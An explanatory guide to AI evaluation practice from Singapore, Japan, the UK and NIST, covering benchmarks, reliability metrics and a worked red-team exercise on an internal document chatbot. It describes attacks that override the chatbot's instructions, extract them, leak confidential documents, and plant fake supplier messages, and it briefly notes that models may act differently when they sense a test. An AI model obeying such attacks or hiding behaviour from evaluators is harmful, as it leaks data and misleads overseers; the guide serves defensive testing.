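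The letter grade also does not show how many prompts the user ran or how serious each failure was. A user can get a grade after running only a few prompts, and one dangerous answer among many harmless ones may not change the grade. Moonshot's detailed results file is more useful because it contains every prompt, response and evaluation.

### A real case: Singapore Airlines' search assistant

Singapore Airlines has a search assistant on its public website that answers travellers' questions from the airline's own databases. The testing company Resaro worked with IMDA and the airline as a third-party evaluator. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes the test design in detail.

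The testers began with five risks much like IMDA's and took into account the airline's existing safeguards, which included instructions before each user's question and a reminder of the main safety rules after it. Inaccurate or incomplete answers remained the main concern, since a mistake about travel requirements could cause financial losses or damage the airline's reputation, and the test focused on these. It left out adversarial questions because the testers judged that the application's guardrails already dealt with them, so it provides no independent evidence that those guardrails work.

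The final set had 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were fully synthetic, and the rest were questions from the airline's internal tests, altered with misspellings, synonyms and similar changes. If that breakdown is exact, the baseline test, which used unaltered questions, consisted entirely of questions that a language model had generated. Real travellers may ask about things that neither the airline's questions nor the synthetic ones cover.

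Resaro used one LLM step to split each answer and its reference answer into claims, then had a judge compare them. For example, suppose a reference answer on visas contains five claims and the assistant's answer contains four, three of which match. Precision is 3 ÷ 4 = 75%, recall is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%, and the F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%.

The F1 score doesn't show where a mistake began, so Resaro also measured whether the assistant had found all the necessary documents, whether it had retrieved irrelevant ones, and whether the retrieved documents supported the claims in its answer. Resaro then repeated the tests with the altered questions to see how well the assistant handled ordinary variation in wording.

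Resaro published no scores for the assistant. The recall of 0.95 in its account is only an example of how to read the metric. Resaro also doesn't report how often the judge agreed with people, although IMDA mentions a review by domain experts. Other companies can still copy the test design. For future tests, Resaro suggests running each question several times and giving more weight to important claims.

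### When the application can act

The airline's assistant only answers questions. An agent that could also rebook flights would need a more elaborate test environment. Singapore AISI advises testers to access the system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier sessions. Testers also have to isolate the test so that it doesn't change real bookings.

How testers should score an agent's steps depends on how much freedom it has. If it has to follow a fixed procedure, testers can check whether it used its tools in the right order. That check could mislead them when the agent can choose its own route, so they would do better to check the final state, such as whether the right passenger now has the right seat. In either case, they should also compare what the agent did with what it told the user.

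The institute also recommends giving partial scores, for example for completing three of four stages, and measuring cost and response time. Reading the logs helps explain failures. Results are still hard to compare between products because each test fits one setting and there is no common standard for reporting results.

### Japan's evaluation perspectives

J-AISI's guide covers more than IMDA's kit, including the quality of training data and the ability to explain and verify a system. Besides version 1.00, there is an English translation of version 1.10, from March 2025, but J-AISI's page for the guide doesn't list it.

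The official summary of version 1.20, Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), gives a desired state for each of the ten original perspectives and examples of the new questions for agents:

| Perspective | Desired state | Example of a question added for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Control of toxic output | The system limits harmful output | Does it adapt its output to the user's condition? |
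| Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation | The system has a way to check facts and doesn't steer users' decisions | Can people observe predefined high-risk tasks, such as publishing information? |
| Fairness and inclusion | Output is unbiased and easy to understand | Can people see whether one-sided information is building up in its history? |
| High-risk and unintended use | Improper use causes no harm | Does it make clear to users that it is a machine? |
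| Privacy protection | Protection matches the importance of the data | Have users consented to its use of private information? |
| Ensuring security | Manipulation causes no leaks, changes or stoppages | Can it reach only the information and tools it needs? |
| Explainability | People can check the basis for an output, within technical limits | Can people see when its goal shifts or information goes missing between steps? |
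| Robustness | Output stays stable after unexpected input | Is it consistent over many exchanges with other agents? |
| Data quality | Training data is in good order and its origin is on record | None |
| Verifiability | People can verify the system from training through to use | None |

Under the privacy protection perspective, J-AISI asks whether a model can refuse a request for personal information that comes with a visual clue about someone, such as when a user uploads a photograph of a face and asks for the person's name and address. The tester still has to choose the test cases, the scoring rule and the pass mark. The pharmacy could prepare 50 such photographs, count every reply that contains a name or address as a failure, and allow no failures. It could add 50 legitimate requests, such as reading the label on a customer's own medicine, to check that the chatbot doesn't refuse all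 photographs.

The main evaluators are the managers responsible for the system. A development manager evaluates it during training and model building, and a provision manager does so when a company builds it into an application. The institute also recommends using experts from inside or outside the organisation who had no direct part in the work, because they can be more objective. It advises repeating evaluations at reasonable points during development, provision and use, with a scope that suits each phase.

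For version 1.20, the institute collected more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 documents on AI agents. It sorted them by impact and by the part of the system involved, then added questions to eight of the ten perspectives. It found no agent risks under data quality or verifiability. The lack of verifiability risks is a little surprising, since a long series of actions is usually harder to check than a single answer.

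Some of that concern falls under a new perspective, *observation and control*, which has two parts. The first, autonomous behaviour, covers whether people can observe and control high-risk tasks such as deleting files or gaining extra access rights. The second covers how the agent interacts with its surroundings, including other agents and physical machines. A tester could ask the pharmacy's ordering agent to clear out old stock records, then check that the system logs and blocks any attempt to delete current ones. The tester could also put a false supplier message in the agent's inbox and see whether the agent replies with customer data.

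## Planning, running and recording a red-team exercise

Real attackers will look for weaknesses that the ten perspectives in Japan's evaluation guide don't cover. J-AISI wrote its red-teaming guide for managers who want to find those weaknesses first. Version 1.10 divides the work into 15 steps in three processes: planning and preparation, planning and conducting attacks, and reporting and improvement plans. An annex explains each step, and three sample documents in Japanese show the records of a finished exercise.

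The samples come from an exercise that J-AISI ran on an actual system, though they read as if the company that owns it had written them. The system is an internal chatbot that the company's staff use for security work. It answers from a store of internal documents, using retrieval-augmented generation. The company wants to protect its know-how and the personal information in the store.

In the table, "managers" are the people in charge of developing and providing the system, and "testers" are the members of the red team who plan and carry out the attacks. The red team also includes experts, such as data scientists and people who know the business, such as doctors or pharmacists for a medical system.

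| Step | Who acts | What they decide or do | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Launch | Managers, or the security or IT department; executives approve | Whether to hold the exercise | Proposal |
| 2. Resources | Managers | Budget, staff, tools and any outside testers | Contract with outside testers |
| 3. Planning | Red team | Scope, type of test and schedule | Red-teaming plan |
| 4. Environment | Red team and managers | Accounts, access and changes to monitoring | Advance notice to affected departments |
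| 5. Escalation | Red team and managers | When to stop and whom to alert | Escalation procedure |
| 6. Risk scenarios | Testers, experts, managers, and security, IT and risk staff | Which harms to test for | Risk worksheet |
| 7. Attack scenarios | Testers | Where and how to attack | List of attack scenarios |
| 8. Attacks | Testers | Which attacks work | Attack procedures and results |
| 9. Record keeping | Red team | What evidence to keep | Logs and screenshots |
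| 10. Clean-up | Red team and affected departments | Close test accounts and restore defences | Notice of completion |
| 11. Analysis | Testers, with other departments | What each finding depends on and could lead to | Material for the results report |
| 12. Results | Testers; managers check the facts | What happened | Results report |
| 13. Final report | Managers | Business impact and priority | Final report |
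| 14. Improvement | Managers; executives approve | Which fixes to make, and in what order | Improvement plan |
| 15. Follow-up | Managers | Whether the fixes worked | Progress reports to executives |

### Planning and preparation

The proposal explains why the company needs the exercise, which system the red team will attack, who will take part and how much the exercise will cost. J-AISI requires testers to be independent of the system's managers. The staffing table in the sample final report lists 17 people. Eight are on the red team, including five testers, and none of the eight is on the project team that runs the system.

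A company without enough skilled testers can hire outside ones. Since they may see confidential material, J-AISI advises a contract that covers secrecy and security measures, forbids subcontracting and allows audits where necessary. The contract can also settle who is liable if the exercise causes damage.

To write the plan, the red team collects diagrams of the system and finds out whether each part is a commercial service, open-source software or the company's own work. The origin of a part largely determines how much of it the testers can see. In a *black-box* test, they know nothing about the system's internals, like most outside attackers. In a *white-box* test, they know the design and may see settings and source code. Testers can usually run only black-box tests on a commercial model, and its terms of use may limit the number of queries.

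The team also chooses whether to attack the live system or a copy. Attacking the live system gives the most realistic result but may disrupt the service, while a copy is safer but may behave differently. The team also chooses a standard of proof. It may only point out that an attack looks possible, or it may gather evidence or carry out the attack in full. Readers of the results need to know which standard applied.

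Before the attacks begin, the red team gets its accounts and warns departments that the exercise could affect them. It may also ask them to relax some monitoring, since the attacks can set off many alarms. But J-AISI wants the results report to state whether the system's operators noticed each successful attack, and relaxed monitoring makes attacks harder to notice. The team should therefore record every defence that was relaxed, and for how long.

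Finally, everyone involved agrees on when to stop and what to do if something breaks. Staff might dismiss a real attack during the exercise as part of the test. The red team reports any urgent, serious weakness at once instead of saving it for the report.

### Planning and conducting attacks

The red team first decides which harms matter most for this system. J-AISI considers seven of its ten perspectives essential here and leaves out explainability, data quality and verifiability. In the worked case, the company set a high standard for controlling harmful output. Its staff need some information about hacking for their work, but the chatbot should still refuse to help with weapons. The company set a low standard for fairness because only employees use the system.

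Several groups then fill in the risk worksheet in turn. The testers describe a weak point and how someone might attack it. Data scientists, security staff and IT staff judge how feasible the attack is and how badly it could affect the system. Managers, business experts and risk staff add the consequences for the company and its users.

In the J-AISI annex, the example of a scoring method gives one to three points for feasibility and one to three for impact. An attack is highly feasible if it needs only common tools and no special knowledge. The total determines the priority:

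- 5 or 6 points (high): fix the current system.
- 3 or 4 points (medium): fix the current system or wait for its next replacement.
- 2 points (low): no action in the current system.

The team wrote seven risk scenarios, such as an employee tricking the chatbot into revealing secrets or someone planting false information in the document store. For each one it wrote three attack scenarios, 21 in total: getting past the input checks, making the model produce something harmful, and getting that output past the output checks.

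The team dropped one of the seven risks, which was that an employee might use the chatbot to read documents without permission. The final report gives no reason, but according to the worksheet, the feasibility was low because nobody managed access rights in this environment, so there were apparently no restrictions to get around. Among other fixes, the company later considered adding access controls. If it adds them, the dropped risk becomes relevant and belongs in the next exercise.

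The attacks themselves had two stages. The testers first used automated tools to try about 10,000 prompts on the language model alone. J-AISI warns that such tools often report successes that aren't real, so people have to check them. The testers then attacked the whole system, using what they had learned to write step-by-step procedures:

| Type of procedure | Carried out | Successful or possibly successful |
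|---|---|---|
| Written in advance | 61 | 4 |
| Modified during the exercise | 12 | 1 |
| Added during the exercise | 27 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 7 |

One of the procedures added during the exercise provided the only evidence for one of the three vulnerabilities in the final report, so a team that used only its planned procedures would have missed that vulnerability.

A single failed attack proves little, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. J-AISI advises testers to define success and set the number of attempts in advance, but it doesn't suggest a number. If an attack works 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, a tester needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

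The team keeps records so that it can prove what it did and repeat the attacks after a fix. Automated tools can usually log their own work. For manual attacks, J-AISI recommends a proxy, software that sits between the tester and the system and captures everything the tester sends. After a successful attack, the tester also takes screenshots of the output and of any sign of how far the damage reached. When the attacks are over, the red team asks the other departments to delete its accounts and restore any defences they relaxed.

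### Reporting and improvement

J-AISI asks for two reports, to separate the facts from their consequences. The testers write the results report, which lists the dates, starting conditions, routes of attack and scenarios. For each successful attack, they add its purpose, the exact input and response, why they counted it as a success, and what harm it could lead to. The managers check this report for factual errors, then write the final report, which covers the impact on the business. Both reports need strict protection because they would help an attacker.

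In its sample final report, the Japan AI Safety Institute groups the seven successful or possibly successful procedures into three vulnerabilities:

| Vulnerability | Procedures | Impact | Feasibility | Priority | Examples of proposed fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users can override the chatbot's standing instructions | 3 | High for three risks, medium for one | Low | Medium | Separate the instructions from users' input; filter attempts to override them |
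| The chatbot reveals confidential documents | 3 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Scan documents for secrecy labels on upload; control access by level of secrecy |
| The chatbot may reveal its standing instructions | 1 | Low | Low | Low | Block their output; detect requests for them |

The company lowered its ratings for one risk without explanation, even though the testers had got the chatbot to reveal confidential material. The risk was that an administrator might upload a confidential document by mistake and that users might then read it. Before the attacks, the company rated both feasibility and impact as high in the worksheet, but in the final report it rated both as medium. J-AISI's scale gives direct leakage of confidential information as an example of high impact. If the company had kept its original ratings, the total would have been 6 points and the current system would have needed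 a fix. Instead, it concluded that it had found no high-risk vulnerabilities and that nothing was urgent.

The raters had changed too. Under J-AISI's method, the red-team leader or another responsible person decides the overall risk before the attacks, and the system's managers rate the findings afterwards. The samples don't show that this caused the lower rating, but managers who rate findings about their own system have an obvious conflict of interest. A company could reduce it by having the testers comment on the final ratings.

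For the third vulnerability, the executive summary states that users can extract the chatbot's instructions, but the detailed results describe the attack as only "possibly" successful. The company presumably had the real instructions on file and could have compared them with what the chatbot displayed.

The team assumed in advance that someone had uploaded a confidential document to the store by mistake, and deliberately set up this condition so that an attack could succeed. The exercise therefore shows that the chatbot would reveal such a document, but it doesn't show that the store contained real ones. J-AISI notes that a real results report need not mention this setup. A team that plants documents in its own exercise should still mention it, so that readers don't mistake a test condition for an actual leak.

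The managers then turn the proposed fixes into an improvement plan, with emergency measures first, then temporary ones, then lasting ones. The plan can also include changes to how people work, such as a second check before anyone uploads a document. Once the executives approve the plan, the red team disbands.

The managers are supposed to confirm that the fixes work by checking settings, reviewing documents or, if necessary, attacking again, but by then the people who found the weaknesses may be busy elsewhere. The original logs let someone else repeat the attacks. J-AISI provides no sample improvement plan or retest record, so a company has to design its own.

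The first exercise should normally take place before release, although the chatbot in the worked case was already in use. J-AISI recommends further exercises at intervals and after changes to the model, its standing instructions, the security measures or the outside environment.

### The British principles for testing safeguards

A company that follows the Japanese guide starts with a system and looks for weaknesses, whereas UK AISI's early 2025 advice for frontier developers starts with a claim about what the safeguards achieve. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles that double as a step-by-step plan, and a short template turns them into questions for the developer to answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes the steps.

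The developer first states what its safeguards must do, and can start from its usage policy. For example, a rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. This turns an instruction to users into a claim about the safeguards that a test can disprove. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and state its assumptions.

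Next, it describes the safeguards, which fall into three types. *System safeguards*, such as filters, stop people with access to the system from getting harmful help. *Access safeguards*, such as bans, keep attackers from accessing the system. *Maintenance safeguards* keep the other two effective over time, for instance through a process for fixing newly reported weaknesses. These principles do not cover protection against theft of the model.

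The developer then gathers evidence. Red teams can attack the safeguards all at once or one at a time, testers can run existing sets of harmful requests, and automated methods can search for weaknesses. UK AISI wants third parties to either collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected.

A safeguard that works at launch may fail later as people find new ways around it, so the developer also plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and this plan together justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to do so. UK AISI sees value in showing the reasoning to outside reviewers and publishing it, redacted if necessary.

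This decision is the hardest part to standardise. The UK AI Security Institute's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, gives an example of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers can challenge each claim in the argument separately.

### Making a claim testable

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguard "holds against a moderately skilled attacker" who wants help breaking into computer networks. As it stands, the claim is almost impossible to disprove. If a tester succeeds, the developer can reply that the tester was unusually skilled or had unusually long to try. To prevent this, the developer can fix the details before the test:

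| Part of the claim | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Skill | Has basic technical knowledge and can adapt published attacks, but has no inside knowledge of the safeguards |
| Time | 40 hours over two weeks |
| Budget | $500 for accounts and tools |
| Access | An ordinary paid account, with all usual limits and bans in force |
| Goal | Get usable help with at least 3 of 10 set tasks, as judged by a security expert |
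| Test | Ten people who fit this description try separately |
| Result that disproves the claim | Anyone reaches the goal |

The skill description is close to the middle level of J-AISI's feasibility scale, and the developer would have to choose the other details itself. Another developer might reasonably allow 200 hours, but a reader can now see the difference.

The setup of a red-team exercise affects what its result means. If the developer exempts the testers from bans to save time, they can test the filters but not the access safeguards. If it gives them the filter's source code, a successful attack doesn't disprove a claim about attackers without inside knowledge. The attack may still matter later, because once an expert publishes a working method, a much less skilled attacker can copy it. This is one reason for regular reassessment.

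The record should also include how long each success took. If the fastest tester reached the goal after 35 hours, the claim has failed, but the safeguard is better than one that fails in ten minutes. The developer could then make a more modest claim about attackers with less time, as long as it also reports the original claim and its failure.

### How exercises go wrong, and how it shows

When an exercise's scope is too narrow, testers often only type prompts into the chat window. The record lists no attacks through the document store, connected tools or other systems, and may exclude parts of the system without giving a reason. J-AISI warns against testing only the language model. A reviewer can compare the system diagram with the list of attacks and mark the parts that nobody attacked.

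Testers who are too close to the builders may share their blind spots or hesitate to embarrass them. The clearest sign of this closeness is someone listed as both a tester and a manager, but the reviewer should also ask who the testers report to and who chose the scenarios. The builders still have to be involved because they know how the system works. Recording who proposed or rejected each scenario makes their influence visible.

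Independence doesn't help much if the testers lack the right knowledge. In comments on the first US draft guidance on misuse risk, CDT (2024), a digital rights non-profit, asked for red teams to include subject experts, learn common ways to bypass safeguards and work in realistic conditions. A record that lists testers only by job title doesn't show whether they met any of these criteria.

A list of findings without severity ratings makes a trivial fault look as serious as a leak of customer records. Ratings without reasons are only a little better, as the worked case shows. The reviewer should look for the scale, the score on each part of it and an explanation of any change. Even the sample report makes a small mistake, giving 4 points to a risk with medium impact and low feasibility that should get 3 on the scale. The mistake doesn't change the risk's priority, and readers can spot it only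 because the report shows both parts of the score.

If nobody retested the system, the record will typically describe a weakness as "fixed" without a date, a version number or a second set of logs. Repeating the attack once isn't enough to show that a fix worked. Suppose an attack worked in 3 of 10 attempts before the fix, and its true success rate was 30%. If the fix did nothing, one new attempt would still fail 70% of the time. Ten new attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time, so ten failures in a row are good evidence that something has changed. The tester should also try variations, because a filter may block only the exact wording of the old attack.

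### When a red team finds nothing

J-AISI says that real attackers may still succeed even if every attack in an exercise fails, because the red team has limited time and resources.

If none of the ten testers in the cyberattack example reaches the goal, and they are a fair sample of the attackers in the claim, the success rate per attacker could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 testers and no successes, that limit falls to about 10%. Even a low rate matters when there are many attackers. If each has a 2% chance of success, ten testers will all fail about 82% of the time, but among 100 real attackers there is about an 87% chance that at least one succeeds.

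When a red team finds no weaknesses, the result is more convincing if the team was capable of finding one. Someone outside the team can check this by planting a known weakness, such as a fake confidential document, without telling the testers. If they miss it, the failure of their other attacks is little evidence that the safeguards work.

The result also covers only what the team tested. In the worked case, the company acknowledged that nobody had checked whether the chatbot's answers were true and that it could not rule out other vulnerabilities. It did not claim that its attacks were sufficient in number or coverage. The 93 unsuccessful procedures therefore only partly support its opinion that the system is generally robust.

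For the cyberattack example, a report could say, "In March, ten testers, each with basic technical knowledge, an ordinary account, $500 and 40 hours, failed to get usable help from version 2.1 with three of our ten tasks." This result would not justify claiming that version 2.1 is secure against cyber misuse, because an attacker may have more time, a better method or a different task in mind.

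## Running an automated benchmark evaluation

In an automated benchmark evaluation, every model gets the same questions and software marks the answers. Red-team results are harder to compare between systems because the team changes its attacks as it goes along. NIST considers automated benchmarks particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but accepts that they can't meet every objective.

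Two documents explain how to run an automated benchmark evaluation. NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. *Best Practice*, completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on this draft. It covers the same steps for third-party evaluators but stops before the interpretation of results, so they still need the last part of NIST's draft.

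AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft, and the Network listed it as one in July, so anyone who claims to have followed it should say which version they used.

### Objective, construct and benchmark

Suppose the pharmacy chain hires an outside evaluator to compare two models it is considering for its chatbot. The evaluator first writes down how the pharmacy will use the result. Testing whether a model could help a poisoner would require different questions and settings.

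The evaluator then defines the construct, the ability that the test is meant to measure. "The ability to tell, from a customer's question in English, whether two non-prescription medicines are safe to take together" would be a better definition than "medical knowledge", which is too vague. The evaluator also lists what the definition leaves out, such as doses and prescription medicines. The Network advises evaluators to measure any component skills separately. If the questions came with long tables, for example, a model could fail because it misread a table, and the score would mix table reading with the ability being tested.

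Next, the evaluator looks for an existing benchmark. Moonshot and Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, both include many public ones. For each candidate, the evaluator reads some questions and decides how closely they match the construct. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) explains that NIST wants evaluators to record whether a benchmark directly measures what they care about or is only a proxy. A pharmacology exam would be a proxy here, because a model can know how a drug works and still misunderstand a customer.

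The benchmark also needs to be hard enough to show differences between the models. If both score 97%, the benchmark is *saturated*, meaning that it no longer separates the best models, and the pharmacy learns little about which to choose. A human baseline helps in interpreting scores, since 60% is close to human performance if pharmacists score 65% but far below it if they score 98%.

According to Smith, NIST expects automated benchmarks to work best for structured tasks with verifiable answers that stay the same over time, and less well for subjective tasks. The Network also warns that automating can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can mark easily. For example, software can check whether the pharmacy's chatbot gave the right verdict on two medicines, but it can't as easily check whether a worried customer would understand the explanation.

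The evaluator also has to consider contamination, which occurs when a model has already trained on the benchmark's questions. Scale kept DualChem's data private for this reason. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions a NIST testbed programme, launched in July, that evaluates models on sequestered data. Another precaution is a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters that benchmark developers put in their files. NIST recommends these strings, according to *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), an article on the French-language technology site DCOD. A model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on the files, but failure to reproduce it doesn't rule out contamination, because the model may have seen the questions in a copy without the string.

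### Designing the protocol

The protocol is the full set of test procedures, including the choice of questions, the prompt format and the scoring method. NIST gives four principles for designing it: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. The Network keeps the first three as principles and treats performance optimisation as a separate step, which it calls capability elicitation.

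To keep results comparable, the Network advises evaluators to always mark every model in the same way, but they may give models different prompts. If one model does best with a worked example and the other with a short instruction, identical prompts could put one of them at a disadvantage. But if the pharmacy has already written its chatbot's instructions and won't change them, both models should get those instructions.

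External validity means the test resembles real use. The pharmacy's customers make spelling mistakes and ask about several things at once, so a test with only neat exam questions would probably give too favourable a result.

Cost control affects scores as well as budgets, because a model allowed to use more computing power often does better. DCOD reports, for example, a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Without a common limit, an agent might outscore another only because it used more tokens.

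The Network's glossary also recommends *preregistration*, in which the evaluators write and approve their experiments and a draft report before starting work on the model. This makes it harder to change the research question after seeing the results.

### Capability elicitation

A model can do badly on a test even though it has the ability being tested. Suppose one of the pharmacy's candidate models answers "it depends" to a third of the questions because the prompt never asks for a yes or no. A clearer prompt might raise its score considerably. Evaluators can look for better prompts by hand or have a language model rewrite them.

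A study of misuse may need to find the highest possible score, while the pharmacy needs to know how the models will perform in its shop. The Network considers elicitation important in both cases and asks evaluators to record every change, the reason for it and its effect. They should also record settings they tried and rejected.

**Sampling settings** control how a model chooses its words. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Temperature* (T) makes this choice more or less predictable by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If "safe" has a probability of 80% and "unsafe" has 20% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes 94% to 6% at 0.5, and 67% to 33% at 2. Two other settings shorten the list of candidates: *top_k* keeps only the k most likely tokens, and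 *top_p* keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Answers can still differ between runs, for instance because of how the provider batches requests. Evaluators should therefore report the temperature and repeat the test.

**Reasoning effort** is how much a model works through a problem before it answers. More effort generally raises both scores and costs, and the gain in scores can be especially large in subjects such as advanced mathematics. If the pharmacy's customers won't wait a minute for a reply, a score at maximum effort would be misleading.

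**The provider** can affect benchmark results even when the model's name stays the same. Companies that host a model may limit how much text it can process at once, or store its weights at lower numerical precision (*quantisation*) to save money. The evaluator should record the provider and any such limits or quantisation.

**Safeguards** can lower a capability score because a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. The evaluator should leave them on for the pharmacy's comparison but would want them off in a test of misuse. The report should state whether they were on and why, along with any attempts to bypass them and how well those attempts worked.

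**The number of trials** is how often the model attempts each question. Running several trials shows how much its answers vary, but doesn't make up for a small or narrow set of questions. The evaluator also has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a particular yes-or-no question correctly, independently on each attempt. Its average score on that question is 30%. Under *pass@5*, which requires only one of five attempts to be right, its chance of success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the majority of five answers counts, the chance is only about 16%. A score reported without its method is therefore almost useless for comparison.

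### Splitting 200 questions

Evaluators who try many prompts and settings need to test them on different questions from the ones they use for the final score. The Network calls not doing this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the items three ways: 2 to 5 for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It refers readers to UK AISI's elicitation protocol for this split.

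If the pharmacy's evaluator has 200 questions, the split could look like this:

| Set | Items | Share of the 200 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 4 | 2% | Trying things by hand and reading the model's answers |
| Tuning | 147 | 73.5% | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 49 | 24.5% | The final score, after tuning has ended |

The evaluator first sets aside the 4 exploratory questions, then divides the remaining 196 three to one, with 147 for tuning and 49 for the final test. No question may appear in two sets, and nobody should look at the 49 test questions during tuning. Random allocation is the simplest method, but near-duplicates should stay in the same set. For example, if the same question about aspirin appears with two brand names, splitting them would let the evaluator tune on a question from the final test.

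Tuning a prompt on the same questions used for the reported score inflates that score, because the winning prompt wins partly by chance. Suppose the evaluator tries 20 prompts, and the model's true accuracy is 60% with each of them. On 49 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 7 percentage points. If the 20 scores vary independently, the best will average about 73%, which overstates the model's accuracy by 13 points. On 49 new questions, the same prompt would average 60%.

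The real inflation would usually be smaller, since different prompts tend to succeed on the same questions. It also shrinks as the number of questions grows. On the 147 tuning questions, the best of the 20 prompts would average about 68%, but this inflated score is not a problem if the evaluator uses it only to choose a prompt.

Splitting the questions makes the final score noisier. If two models have true accuracies of 60% and 70% and their results are independent, the weaker one has about a 17% chance of matching or beating the stronger one on 49 questions. With all 200 questions, the chance would be about 2%. An evaluator who intends to test only the pharmacy's fixed instructions has nothing to tune and would do better to use nearly all the questions for the score.

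The Network cautions that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. With 10,000 questions, the evaluator could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for the final score. With only 40, reserving a quarter for the score would leave just ten questions, so the evaluator would do better to find more first.

### Code, runs and bugs

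The evaluator turns the protocol into code, preferably with existing software such as Inspect or Moonshot, since custom code introduces its own errors. The Network recommends numbering each version so that anyone can trace a score to the test that produced it. For example, a bug fix might change version 1.0.0 to 1.0.1, while a new design would become 2.0.0. Keeping the questions, the model connection and the scoring in separate modules lets the evaluator change one without affecting the others.

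The first runs should be small, so that the evaluator can check that the software saves its logs and that the scores look plausible before paying for a full run. The evaluator should label each log as a debugging, tuning or final run, so that no one later mistakes a good tuning result for the final score.

Debugging continues throughout the evaluation. The evaluator reads transcripts, especially of failed attempts, to see whether the model misunderstood the instructions, used the wrong format or refused in a subtle way. For example, if a model writes "No, don't combine these" and the scoring code accepts only "unsafe", the error is in the code. The evaluator then has to fix the code and rescore both models.

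Some problems are harder to detect. A model may behave differently, without saying so, if something in a question suggests a test. It may also find the answers online, and Smith reports that NIST considers the choice of whether to allow internet access particularly consequential for this reason.

The Network advises comparing results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores to catch a provider that serves a weakened model. That set seems much too small for this. An unweakened model with 80% accuracy has an 18% chance of getting at most two of four questions right, while a weakened one with 60% accuracy has a 48% chance of getting at least three. A few hundred questions from a benchmark for which the developer has published a score would be a better check.

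### What the documents add and leave out

The Network says it complements NIST's draft with more specific advice for third-party evaluators, particularly on elicitation. The split is the clearest example because it gives an evaluator numbers to start from. The Network also acknowledges that outside evaluators often have small budgets, but it leaves open which practices they should put first. An evaluator who can pay for either more trials or a second judge, but not both, therefore gets no guidance on which to choose.

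NIST's AI 800-2 covers agent systems as well as language models, but the Network leaves out agent tests, although it considers many of its practices useful for them. It also excludes red teaming, human uplift studies, assessments of specialist professional work and *propensity evaluations*, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

AI 800-2 also does not cover red teaming or human uplift studies. An evaluator who follows both documents may therefore learn how many drug questions a model answers correctly, but not whether a customer can trick the finished chatbot or will act safely on its advice.

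### Accuracy and reliability

Four researchers make the most detailed objection to the draft in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). They argue that current benchmark evaluations focus almost entirely on accuracy, so they don't show whether a system is reliable. Two agents with the same average score can fail in very different ways.

A study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from early 2024 to late 2025, found that accuracy rose steadily over that period but overall reliability improved only marginally. The study included more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. The published version, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), covers 15 models on two benchmarks and reaches the same conclusion.

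The researchers divide reliability into four parts:

- *Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is whether it still works when a tool fails or someone rewords the request.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate.
- *Safety*, in their narrow sense, depends on how often it breaks set rules and how much harm follows.

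One of their formulas measures how consistently an agent performs across repeated runs, which average accuracy can conceal. For each task, they calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs, and then average the results over all tasks. Suppose two ordering agents each attempt ten tasks five times. Agent A always completes the same six tasks and always fails the other four. Agent B completes every task in three of its five runs. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but A's consistency is 1 and B's is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. The pharmacy could give the four tasks A fails to a person, but it would have to check every order B handles.

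Five runs per task give only a rough measure of consistency. An agent that succeeds or fails at random, with a 50% chance each time, should score 0, but it will average 0.2 with five runs per task and 0.5 with two. Consistency scores are therefore comparable only if the number of runs is the same.

The agents in the study often handled technical faults such as timeouts well, but failed when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. Most could not tell which tasks they would get wrong. The researchers checked transcripts from a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench and found that the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds. They also found errors in the benchmark's answer key. When they used only verified tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent, because the original key had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong.

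Rabanser and colleagues' overall predictability score depends partly on raw accuracy, although they describe their measures as independent of it. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.76, while one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% scores 0.91, even though both are equally well calibrated. This makes the study's main finding a little more striking, since rising accuracy alone should have raised the predictability score.

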